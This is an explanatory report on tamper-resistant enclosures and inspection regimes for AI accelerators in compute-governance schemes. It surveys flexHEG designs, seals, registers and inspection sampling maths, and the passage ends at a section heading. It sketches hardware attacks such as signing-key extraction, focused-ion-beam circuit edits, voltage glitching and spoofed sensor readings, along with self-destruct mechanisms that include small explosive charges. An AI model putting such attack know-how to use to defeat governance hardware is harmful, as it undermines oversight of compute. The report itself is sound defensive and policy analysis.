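# Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI accelerators when the operator is the adversary

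## What an enclosure has to protect, and from whom

A tamper-resistant enclosure is a physical barrier that keeps people away from the electronics inside it, or at least makes their entry slow, costly or noticeable. Manufacturers have put cryptographic processors in such enclosures for decades. AI governance researchers now propose doing the same with accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs, together with their memory and circuit boards. Unusually, the enclosure would have to keep out the accelerator's own operator, meaning whoever runs the data centre and can touch the hardware, whether a developer, a cloud company or a state. It would contain governance hardware, the components that act on behalf of someone other than the operator to report or limit what the accelerator computes.

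A state might let a rival run its most capable AI model if the rival promises not to train away the model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with weapons. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of arrangement controlled deployment. The model runs only on particular machines held by the rival, and its developer is confident that nobody there can modify it, pass it on or strip the safeguards. A company could make a similar promise to its own regulator.

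Breaking the promise takes little computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). One per cent of that work would occupy about 160 such chips for as long as the original run took, or more chips for less time. This is nearly invisible from outside a large data centre, and Ansari notes that power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. The only direct evidence comes from hardware inside the data centre, which belongs to the party that made the promise.

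### From the die to the rack

The compute die is the piece of silicon in an accelerator that does the arithmetic. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has two, with 336 billion transistors in all. Nearby stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 288 gigabytes per GPU, hold the model's weights while it runs. A board that NVIDIA calls a superchip joins GPUs to a general-purpose processor, or CPU. Each liquid-cooled tray holds two superchips and the network cards, and a full rack of trays holds 72 GPUs.

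A GPU's bandwidth falls with distance from the die. Each Rubin GPU can exchange 22 terabytes a second (TB/s) with its memory, 3.6 TB/s with the other GPUs in its rack, and about 0.2 TB/s with the wider network through its network cards. A monitor on a network card would be far easier to fit than one on the die, but it would have direct access to only roughly a hundredth as much traffic as can pass between the die and memory.

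Governance would rely on secrets and checks at several of these levels. NVIDIA fuses an identity key into the GPU itself, and each GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors for management and security, according to Petrie and Aarne. Network cards run their own firmware (the low-level code inside a component), as does the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to monitor, update and power-cycle a server. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add an auditable guarantee processor that checks the accelerator's work from inside the same sealed enclosure.

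The enclosure could surround a single chip, a board, a tray, a whole rack or even the building. In each case, confidential data that leaves or enters the enclosure needs encryption, because the operator can tap any cable outside it.

### What a physical attacker gains

Someone outside the data centre learns about an accelerator through attestation, in which the device uses its secret key to sign a report of which hardware and software are running. The report can be trusted only if genuine software produced it, so each layer of software must check the layer above it. These checks start with the root of trust, the component whose key and code every other security check on the device relies on.

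*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the manufacturer, describes how this works on two recent generations of chip. A root of trust on the die verifies the fused key and the GPU's identity. Secure boot then loads only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. The customer's software requests an attestation report and starts its work only if the report passes.

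The most valuable target for an attacker who has the machine on a bench is the signing key, which makes it unnecessary to break the cryptography in this chain. A signature proves only that the signer held the key, so an ordinary computer with a copy can issue reports that appear to come from a compliant accelerator while the real one does something else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies this use of a copied private key as one of the dangers of tampering. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch for encrypting traffic across a cluster, every device holds the session keys of the devices that send to it, so compromising one device would also let an attacker read or forge its neighbours' messages.

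An attacker can alter a check without extracting the key. They can change the circuit or firmware that permits or blocks a computation, or reset a counter of operations so that the chip signs a false total with its genuine key. Chipmakers use the tools for this kind of work themselves, to find manufacturing faults. One is the focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that images, cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale and can alter a finished circuit. O'Gara and colleagues note that such machines are getting cheaper. One cruder method is to disturb the supply voltage, which on chips without countermeasures can defeat secure boot and let unsigned firmware run.

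A skilled operator may also be able to feed the guarantee processor false input without tampering with its key or its logic. A guarantee processor that measures power draw, or reads the accelerator's memory over a shared connection, depends on wiring that runs through other components. If the operator substitutes readings from an innocent workload, the processor would then certify, under a genuine key, a computation that never took place. Petrie and Aarne raise this worry about memory reads over PCIe, the standard connection inside servers, and about management modules that sit off the main data path. The enclosure therefore has to cover the sensors and their wiring as well as the chip that holds the key, unless the design has some other means of catching false readings.

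Petrie and Aarne also list threats that even a perfect enclosure would not stop by itself: firmware bugs, badly specified rules, backdoors inserted during design or manufacture, secret links between supposedly separate clusters, and theft of the keys that authorise flexHEG devices.

### Why confidential computing does not settle the matter

Current accelerators already have a root of trust, secure boot, attestation and encrypted connections. NVIDIA sells these features as confidential computing, which protects data and code during processing by isolating them in a trusted execution environment. Governance might be able to use them for some purposes, but NVIDIA designed them for a different threat model.

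In the cloud, a tenant rents a machine from a host it does not fully trust, so the system protects the tenant's computation from the host. In the treaty case, the host and tenant are the same party, and an outsider wants to know what that party is computing. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a new threat model in which the users themselves could be the attackers. Attestation makes it harder to falsify a record of what ran, but a developer can still run something else on the same chips without any record, as Petrie and Aarne observe.

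NVIDIA is also fairly open about the limits of its physical protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur place "basic physical attacks" within the scope of the design, by which they mean devices inserted on a connection, such as PCIe or the memory bus, to record traffic. "Sophisticated physical attacks" appear on the list of threats out of scope. For a cloud customer that is a reasonable place to stop, since a large cloud company has little reason to take a laboratory to its own servers. A state under a treaty might have every reason. (Researchers in 2025 published physical attacks on confidential computing, which belong with the costs of defeat further on.)

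Outsiders have trouble judging how much protection lies between those two categories. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), independent researchers tried to reconstruct the system from scattered public information. They could instrument only the GPU's kernel module, its one open-source component, and relied on reasoned speculation for some of the rest.

Confidential computing now works across several GPUs. Both the flexHEG papers and Ansari count its earlier inability to do so as a central weakness, since that would rule out any serious training run. The white paper's August 2025 update describes up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one protected environment, with encrypted links between them. For the newer Vera Rubin rack, VentureBeat reports encryption on every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Attesting a rack as one system is still work in progress, judging by the programme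 of the CC Summit (2026), where an NVIDIA talk in June listed it as a challenge. These changes let a tenant verify more about a host, but laboratory attacks remain out of scope.

### Seals, alarms and two kinds of cheat

Physical protection can reveal tampering or respond to it. A tamper-evident device leaves a trace that an inspector can find, ideally quickly and cheaply, but does not stop the attack. A tamper-responsive device senses the intrusion and immediately erases its keys or disables the chip. Writers in the field also use "tamper-proof", sometimes loosely. O'Gara and colleagues define the word in terms of attackers' budgets. In their usage, tamper-proof measures defeat every relevant attacker, while tamper-resistant ones are too expensive for only some attackers to defeat.

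Erasing an accelerator's key is different from disabling the chip. Erasure protects secrets and prevents forged reports. Without its key, the accelerator can no longer be used to prove anything to anyone, but the operator can still use it to compute.

How much of this protection is needed depends on how much the operator minds being caught. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to go undetected, while an overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly. O'Gara and colleagues, who take their scheme from earlier work by Aarne and others, add a milder category of operators who spend little on attacks and are very averse to discovery. Petrie and Aarne base four threat models on the distinction between covert and overt adversaries.

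**Domestic oversight.** A company answers to its own government, which makes it a covert adversary. Fear of whistleblowers keeps the circle of conspirators small, although the Volkswagen emissions fraud involved dozens of employees. Tamper evidence with random inspections should be enough, because the company can tamper only with as many devices as it could plausibly report lost. Petrie and Aarne think that attestation on existing chips may be enough, even without a special enclosure. This reasoning is slightly weaker for the promise about safeguards, because 160 accelerators would suffice for fine-tuning. In a fleet of 100,000, that is one in 625, and an inspectorate would have to be strict about missing units to notice.

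**Treaty verification.** Here the operator is a state with perhaps hundreds of specialists and advanced tools, but it is still a covert adversary. Tamper evidence, backed by inspections and intelligence work, suffices in principle, because a state that openly broke the seals would reveal its violation to the other parties. The harder problem is that the states under verification may help design the hardware. One of them could steer the enclosure towards a design that is vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack, and Petrie and Aarne concede that such flaws may be very hard to rule out.

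**Treaty enforcement.** The hardware is supposed to keep a state within a treaty's limits even after the state decides to abandon the treaty. The state may attack openly, with thousands of experts, and a seal is useless against an adversary that doesn't need to hide its tampering. The accelerator has to disable itself permanently before the attacker can bypass the rules. Escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions of chips, so the state would need to turn one successful attack into a routine. Whether it can depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each chip takes.

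When an enclosure protects a developer's own systems, the attacker is an outside thief or a rogue employee, and the operator wants the enclosure to work. Securing most of the devices is not enough, because an attacker who opens just one can steal a valuable model. The enclosure needs to erase keys and data on intrusion and reveal the breach. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each accelerator send a regular all-clear signal and investigating any that stop sending it.

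A state that hosts its rival's model does not fit into any one of these categories, because it is an operator that may be both an overt adversary, as in treaty enforcement, and a thief of weights. If it can extract the weights from one machine, it can use its own unsealed hardware to strip the model's safeguards, and disabling the other machines afterwards achieves nothing. A controlled deployment therefore needs an enclosure that holds against a state every time, which is the most demanding version of the problem. A promise about only the total amount of training demands far less of the enclosure, since a few compromised chips barely change the total.

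Advocates propose four ways to meet these needs. The first is to put the accelerator in an enclosure that disables it on intrusion, the second is to rely on seals and inspectors, the third is to spread the protection through the chip itself, and the fourth is to keep the verification hardware physically separate from the accelerator. They disagree about whether an enclosure can detect a skilled intruder, how much it would cost to defeat the protection per chip and at scale, whether accelerators can be cooled, connected and repaired once sealed in, and who can trust the enclosure's contents and the disabling mechanism.

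## The case for an enclosure that disables the accelerator

*Physical Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes two early tamper-resistant devices, the IBM 3848 and the VISA security module. Both were small computers in strong metal cases, and opening the case erased the memory that held their keys. The flexHEG proposal applies the same idea to accelerators, but an operator who broke in would lose the accelerator as well as its keys.

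### How the proposal changed

The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In his original vision, every chip would carry rules that many states had agreed on, apply them automatically and report nothing to anyone. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, turned this vision into two requirements. First, there must be no technically viable way to bypass the compliance check, even by very sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. Second, decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. One advertised benefit was that nobody would need chip registries or human inspections.

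Later that month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into an interim design. ARIA then commissioned a fuller report in three parts, dated April 2025. The first two are the overview by Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple and the technical study by Petrie and Aarne. The third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers diplomacy and what states would need before they could trust the devices.

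In the memo's interim design, an intrusion always wipes the secrets and ruins the accelerator. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues keeps the wiping but makes ruining the accelerator optional. Enforcing rules is also optional, since the guarantee processor can instead just verify claims that the operator chooses to make.

Petrie and colleagues give several reasons for the retreat. A chip cannot detect intent, so it cannot distinguish a user who looks for software flaws to repair them from one who wants to exploit them. States might regard binding rules as an infringement of their sovereignty. And nobody could reasonably trust the enclosure and the update process to be flawless before the technology had been widely used. Early versions would therefore probably need occasional physical inspections, which require a registry of owners and locations. This is a large concession, because the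 enclosure was meant to make inspectors unnecessary. Its cost now has to be justified by what it adds to inspections.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer with an open design. It has to be simple enough for outsiders to audit, yet fast enough to redo a sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about as much computing power as one of the 192 similar processing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU. It also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and hardware for cryptography.

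Software might do part of this job without new hardware. For example, zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation ran as claimed without revealing its contents. The think tank IFP considers them far too expensive for AI currently, and argues that without hardware protection there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring.

A processor that observes the accelerator from outside its data path is vulnerable to false readings. The interlock design therefore puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator, where it can record, encrypt or stop the traffic. The guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the chip maker has less to disclose and the same design can work with several kinds of accelerator.

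The interlock could be a block on the compute die, a separate piece of silicon beside it, part of the high-bandwidth memory, or a component on the network. The closer it is to the die, the more data it has to handle. Assuming that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an NVIDIA H100 would use about 0.5% of its computing power to encrypt the PCIe traffic that leads to the wider network, about 3% for the faster links between neighbouring GPUs, and about 11% for all traffic to memory. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load.

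They prefer to start with the network card, because outside companies could replace it without redesigning the GPU, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary in its cloud. But in current racks, the GPUs exchange most of their data over direct links that bypass the network card. An interlock on the card therefore controls all traffic into and out of the enclosure only if the enclosure surrounds every GPU that shares those links, which can mean a whole rack of 72. The designer also has to close other connections, such as the management controller's, or route them through the interlock.

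### One training job from start to finish

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a developer wants to train a model on several thousand flexHEG accelerators. Petrie and Aarne sketch how the guarantee processors could enforce the limit together.

The developer first switches every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory. On restarting, each guarantee processor sets a new session number and resets its operation counter to zero. The developer then declares which accelerators will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its intended recipients, either in a local table or by requesting approval from an external authority. It generates a random session key, encrypts it, and sends it to the approved recipients. Anyone tapping the cables between enclosures now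 sees only ciphertext, and an undeclared accelerator cannot read the data.

Training data presents a loophole because a developer could do part of the training elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as ordinary data. The interlock therefore computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters from outside and records how much there is. An auditor can later confirm having inspected data with the same fingerprint. Alternatively, the rules could require proof that the data existed some months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by stringing together permitted runs.

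During training, each guarantee processor counts its own accelerator's operations, which it can do using the accelerator's performance counters, incoming instructions or power use. When the accelerator sends results to another accelerator, the interlock attaches its log of how much computation each machine contributed to them. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each machine.

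The separate entries prevent double counting. If accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. With a single running total, A would add its 2,000 to the incoming 3,000 and arrive at 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators would occupy roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne regard this as small next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange, although it would be a larger share of the traffic in a training method that relied on frequent short messages.

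If the total reaches the limit, the guarantee processors halt the run. Otherwise the finished weights leave with a signed certificate of the operations used to produce them. The rules could also require the weights to leave only in encrypted form, so that only an approved flexHEG device could use them. A state hosting its rival's model would receive encrypted weights, and its guarantee processors would decrypt them inside the enclosure and run only the agreed model with its safeguards in place.

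Without the enclosure, this scheme would be fragile. Resetting the counter on one accelerator hides only a small part of a large run, but an operator with complete control of one guarantee processor could use it to pass on a partly trained model with a false history. The uncompromised devices would then start counting again from near zero. Separate records of how every chip in the data centre was used might expose the fraud, but a limit on each run depends on nearly every enclosure resisting tampering.

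### Why breaking in has to cost the accelerator

A seal cannot stop a state from openly leaving a treaty, and according to the memo, the threat of punishment may not always stop it either. A later penalty may fail to deter a violation that would by then have caused a catastrophe or put the violator beyond reach.

With an enclosure that destroys its contents, that state can either keep the accelerators and obey the rules, or try to remove the rules and probably lose the accelerators. It can no longer keep the same machines and use them freely, which is what made cheating attractive.

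Petrie and colleagues describe a voluntary version called a binding commitment. A state accepts a rule on its own accelerators for a fixed period and cannot withdraw until the period ends. Other states can verify that it has made this commitment. Rivals could take turns, each committing a small batch of accelerators and waiting for the other to match it. They could also promise to renew each commitment some time before it expires, so that a refusal to renew would give the other side warning.

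The best objection is that detection may be enough. Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement based on verification alone holds if violations are detected quickly enough that a defector has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, the parties put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and they value victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

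If keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing, a rough estimate of the value of defection is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is roughly break-even. If a defector had a 90% chance of winning instead of 75%, defection would be worth about 1.2 and the agreement would be at risk. So the case for destroying accelerators is strongest where a short head start could decide the outcome. Where the other states would have time to respond, a disabling enclosure adds much less to a good system of inspection.

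The commitment may also be temporary. As Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, a state that can make its own accelerators can gradually leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones. The enclosure would delay such a state only until it had built a new fleet. It would more tightly constrain a state that depends on imports, and this difference might make it hard to persuade states to accept the arrangement.

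What the enclosure has to destroy depends on what the operator has promised. Quickly erasing the keys that decrypt the weights may be enough when a state hosts a rival's model, but the enclosure has to ruin the chip when a state promises to limit its own training.

### From erased keys to broken silicon

Erasing keys is the mildest response and the easiest to add to existing equipment. Petrie and colleagues imagine early systems with locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors that wipe the memory if someone gains unauthorised access. An outside supplier could build such a system to erase keys held in its own component, but removing the identity key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU would need NVIDIA's cooperation. In either case, the erasure has to finish before the attacker reaches the keys.

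Because erasure leaves the silicon working, a designer can try to make the accelerator useless by encrypting something it needs to run, such as its firmware, with the key that an intrusion erases. The makeshift systems in the 2025 overview could similarly wipe the boot ROM, which holds the first code the device runs. Either measure would stop a casual thief, who would have no way to restart the accelerator.

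A state with one working copy of the missing firmware could revive every accelerator of that model, because they all run the same code. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. They also consider withholding the finely tuned settings that an accelerator needs, but a leak of the tuning procedure would defeat that too. Giving each device its own key doesn't solve the problem, because all the devices depend on the same firmware and tuning procedure.

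To prevent further use, the enclosure has to damage the chip when it detects an intrusion. One approach is to charge capacitors during normal operation, then discharge them at a voltage high enough to destroy critical circuits. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good candidate for retrofitting because it requires only fairly simple additional circuits and leaves the main die unchanged, but they describe no test of it. The designer would have to show that the surge ruins the expensive parts, not just parts a technician could replace. The enclosure should also erase keys, since a disabled chip may still contain readable secrets.

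Antifuses would damage the chip from the inside. An antifuse is a gap in a circuit that becomes a permanent connection when a high voltage crosses it, the reverse of an ordinary fuse. A chip maker could scatter thousands or millions of them across the die and design the chip to work only while they are in the right state. An intrusion would switch large numbers of them at once, leaving the attacker no single part to replace. Petrie and Aarne call this highly effective, but only the chip maker can do it, and only in a new design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and builds the off-switch itself into the chip.

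Waiting for a new design could take years. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding a change to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. They also use an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that older accelerators remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears. Together, these estimates give 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work until protected accelerators displace unprotected ones.

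The most drastic proposals destroy the chip with heat or a small explosive charge. The 2024 memo mentions nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat very quickly, and Petrie and Aarne describe it as experimental. It would stop the chip from computing and damage structures that an attacker might want to study, but whoever packages the chip would probably need to be involved in placing it on the chip's surface.

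*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, proposes a cheaper version that uses a mass-produced industrial charge costing about $9. The charge needs no change to the chip, and so no help from its maker. The talk argues that destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasure, because an adversary with unlimited time can image a surviving chip and extract what it holds. Licensed specialists tested the idea on NVIDIA's P100, an older data-centre GPU. The charge dislodged, shattered or pulverised the chip in five of eight tests, and in the other three the chip survived or the result was unclear.

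These tests show that a small charge can destroy a GPU, but not that it will do so reliably across a whole fleet, as a treaty would require. The $9 figure also excludes sensors, containment and certification. The BSides Las Vegas speaker calls the approach suitable for immediate deployment, but leaves two things for future work: integration with advanced tamper detection, and a certified container that people could handle and transport without a licence. Operators might need permits for storage and shipping, trained staff, and procedures for maintenance and disposal. A large data centre seems unlikely to accept tens of thousands of explosive devices on these terms when the capacitor approach might achieve the same result. The talk is most useful for showing that the destructive component itself need not be expensive or exotic.

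Each of these responses works only if the sensors detect the intrusion and trigger the damage before the attacker disables the guarantee processor, copies a key or cuts the connection between the sensors and the disabling mechanism. Petrie and colleagues would keep detection and response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the damage remotely.

### Power cuts, batteries and the missing signal

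The enclosure's sensors cannot detect tampering without power. If they relied on the data centre's electricity, an attacker could unplug the accelerator, wait for any stored charge to drain and open the enclosure undetected. Protection also has to continue while accelerators are in transit, in a warehouse or waiting for repair, when they would normally be unplugged.

The 2024 memo has three suggestions. Carriers could supply electricity during shipment, as they do for refrigerated goods. The enclosure could contain a battery. Or the disabling mechanism could need power to stay inactive, so that losing power would trigger destruction. This third design would prevent an operator from defeating the mechanism by unplugging it, but every flat battery would also destroy an accelerator. If one battery in a thousand failed early, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 without any attack.

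Petrie and Aarne allow for a battery either inside or outside the enclosure. An external battery is easy to replace but also easy for the operator to disconnect. An internal one has to last for the accelerator's working life, including time in storage, because replacing it would mean opening the enclosure. An enclosure that derives its key from its own physical structure (a physically unclonable function) can work without continuous power, but it may take seconds to produce the key, while active sensors can respond within milliseconds.

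The clock also needs continuous power. Under one flexHEG option, the guarantee processor would block the accelerator unless it received a new licence or firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. If the operator could stop the clock by cutting the power, the old licence would never expire. Counting the accelerator's operating cycles would avoid the need for a clock, but the operator could then leave an accelerator idle and secretly save up its permitted use.

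Someone outside also needs to learn that a break-in has occurred. The operator controls the network cables and can block an alarm message. Petrie and Aarne's regular "all OK" signal avoids this problem because its absence serves as the alarm. An intrusion erases the key, so the device can no longer sign the signal and the operator cannot forge it. A missing signal gives the owner of a valuable model a reason to stop sending data to that machine, and gives treaty members a reason to send an inspector. The signal cannot restrain a state that has openly withdrawn from the treaty. Ordinary faults and power cuts would also interrupt it, so somebody has to investigate each interruption.

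### What exists so far

The 2025 report is inconsistent about how strong the enclosure would be. The overview calls for one that could resist even highly motivated states, but the technical study, dated the same month, says states can probably compromise the best enclosures available today. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, and knew of no public break of any of them. IBM and Private Machines sell these devices, and their makers publish little about the defences. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate what it would cost a state to defeat each additional device.

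Their answer to this weakness is that breaking in only has to cost more than it gains. Disablement helps because every failed attempt disables an accelerator. But a state with a large fleet can tolerate many failures. Suppose an attack ruined nine accelerators for every one it freed. A state that started with 100,000 would end up with 10,000 unrestricted ones, more than half the number that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. A state that wants its rival's weights may need to succeed only once. Accepting that some break-ins may succeed is therefore compatible with using enclosures to make large-scale cheating expensive, but it undermines the promise that a rival could safely host a dangerous model today.

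Teams have begun to build parts of the system. The 2024 memo set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the readiness of each component on a standard scale, with none above level 6, and set a goal of at least level 7 for all of them. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues describes a proof of concept, then under construction, that used off-the-shelf parts and open-source hardware and software. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. Its builders wanted other researchers to be able to improve the design, and did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention an existing flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator through high-resolution measurements of its power use.

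TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" and would stop attackers from stealing weights or disabling governance mechanisms. The jobs included designing and prototyping the tamper-detecting layers. The notice gives no test results to support the company's claims about its product.

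Another team, listed in the PL Network directory, is designing open, tamper-proof hardware that could check its own use against rules and disable itself after a violation. The team says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and raised seed funding from philanthropists. Philanthropic funding, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation, also paid for the explosive tests. A public demonstration can show that the components work together, but testing whether they keep out a state would require a red team (hired attackers) with laboratory equipment, plenty of sample devices and time to learn from failed attempts.

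Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside effort to develop a working flexHEG would cost between $10 million and $100 million. If it proved easy to integrate with existing machines, deployment could follow in two to four years. Their roadmap begins with a tamper-evident enclosure rather than one that disables the accelerator, and they expect adapting it from existing seals, locks and cameras to take two to ten person-years. An enclosure able to withstand an overt attack by a state could become a separate project if promising approaches emerge. They suggest governments with access to classified research may be better placed to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible.

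## The case for seals and inspection

If inspectors can visit an enclosure, it only has to preserve a trace of any break-in until they arrive. This is much easier than keeping a state out, or ruining the accelerator before an intruder reaches the guarantee processor. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence instead of absolute tamper-proofing.

Ansari's standard for protection depends on the attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly attack firmware and licensing software. Well-funded groups outside government could also physically attack selected chips. Against both, protection is good enough if defeating it costs more than obeying the rules. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, so against states Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence. An inspector might find it on the device, in a cross-section of the chip,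 or as a discrepancy in a register of devices. Ansari also considers it economically implausible that even a state would edit thousands of chips one by one.

The model for this approach is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA (2025) reports that it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025 and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities during 2024. Its inspectors check a state's declared stocks on site but do not guard the material, and the agency supplements their visits with remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

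Petrie and Aarne also accept this standard for verifying a treaty, and expect that 2 to 10 person-years of work on a tamper-evident enclosure could lead to deployment in one to three years. Accelerators with protection designed into the silicon would take longer to replace current ones. A tamper-evident enclosure is quicker partly because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They aim only for a "best-effort" design that data centres can fit to existing machines, ideally with test results from a red team.

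### Seals, markings, cameras and repairs

A seal records tampering, but it does not delay an intruder as a lock does or summon guards as an alarm does. Johnston (2006) explains in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a seal can be easy to break as long as it is difficult to repair. Johnston objects to calling seals "tamper-proof" because a seal that nobody could damage would not record anything.

Some of the seals used in nuclear inspections are loops of optical fibre. The inspector threads the loop through a hasp, photographs the pattern at the end of the fibre bundle, and photographs it again at the next visit. If someone has cut or replaced the bundle, the pictures differ. A unique surface marking works the same way without a loop. For example, the inspector might photograph randomly scattered particles in a clear coating over the enclosure's joint. Opening the joint disturbs the pattern, and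 a duplicate enclosure would have a different one.

The inspectorate also needs to know which devices exist. Ansari proposes a register that follows each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for declared material. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. But chips are not radioactive, so an undeclared chip is harder to detect at a border than nuclear material, and sampling from the register will not find it.

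A register also cannot show whether anyone has altered a chip. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, warn against confusing inventory with security. They found that radio tags, which nuclear sites were starting to consider for inventory, were easy to counterfeit or move from one object to another.

Cameras cover the time between visits. Data centres usually have them already, as Petrie and Aarne note, but the operator controls the recordings. Johnston and colleagues found that much surveillance equipment had little or no protection against tampering. An inspectorate would therefore want its own cameras in sealed housings, and a way to detect missing or substituted footage.

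Repairs give the operator a legitimate reason to open an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest reducing the need for maintenance and controlling access when maintenance is unavoidable, so that a repair cannot disguise an attack. Such a procedure might require the operator to report the fault beforehand, allow an inspector or camera to monitor the work, record every part that goes in or out, and accept a new seal afterward. The procedure could become very burdensome if accelerators need frequent repairs.

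Fitting the seals is a weak point under a treaty. The people who fit seals usually own the building and worry about intruders, but under a treaty the suspect owns the building and the inspectors spend much of their time outside it. The host may also forbid inspectors to touch the equipment, so that they can only watch its staff fit and remove the seals. Johnston and colleagues call this a "backwards" security problem and say that conventional seals make it easy for the staff to cheat while fitting or removing them. They recommend short-notice inspections and rules that let inspectors keep the used parts of seals for examination.

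### What a random inspection can find

Suppose an operator has altered T of its N accelerators. An inspector who picks one at random has a T/N chance of picking an altered one, and notices the tampering with probability d. Each inspection therefore exposes the operator with probability dT/N and fails to do so with probability 1 − dT/N. If the inspector checks n accelerators, and each check succeeds or fails independently, the chance of missing all the tampering is about

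(1 − dT/N)^n.

This estimate is slightly pessimistic, because a real inspector would not check the same accelerator twice, but the difference is negligible when n is small compared with N. The table uses a fleet of 100,000 and assumes that an inspector notices half of the altered devices they check. The middle row covers the group of 160 accelerators that could be used to strip a large model's safeguards in about the time its original training took.

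| Altered accelerators | Chance that 600 inspections miss them all | Inspections needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | about 600 |
| 160 | 62% | about 3,700 |
| 10 | 97% | about 52,000 |

Inspection is good at catching mass tampering but poor at catching a few altered devices. If each check took half an hour, 600 checks would take one person 300 hours, which is a reasonable amount of work for verifying a limit on the total amount of training. An operator who freed 1,000 accelerators would gain only 1% of the fleet's computing power and would probably get caught. The 52,000 checks needed to find ten altered devices would take one person about 13 years of full-time work.

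Repeated inspections make it more likely that altered chips will be found. Meta's Llama 3 training run lasted 54 days, according to Petrie and Aarne, so 1% of that work would take a single chip about 8,600 days. The operator can use many altered chips briefly or a few for a long time. With 600 inspections a month, spread evenly, the chance of discovery before the work ends is about 58% either way, because halving the number of altered chips doubles the time they are exposed. The operator therefore gains nothing by using fewer chips, unless it can remove them before an inspector asks for them. The evidence remains after the work ends, so later inspections may still find it, although by then the operator has the model.

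The value of d deserves more suspicion than the other numbers because it doesn't account for false alarms. An inspector who declared half of all seals broken at random would also catch half of the altered devices, but would wrongly accuse the operator over half of the untouched ones. Even with a false alarm rate of 1% and 1,000 altered accelerators in the fleet, 600 inspections would detect about three altered devices and raise about six false alarms. The inspectorate would need a slower, more reliable test to tell them apart, such as examining the device in a laboratory.

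Physical inspection is the only verification method in Ansari's survey rated as deployable now, but it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Ansari also cites an auditing scheme by Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests on samples of hardware, and its designers consider that level not yet feasible. So the visits need no new technology, but the tests that would make them reliable might.

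### How seals have performed

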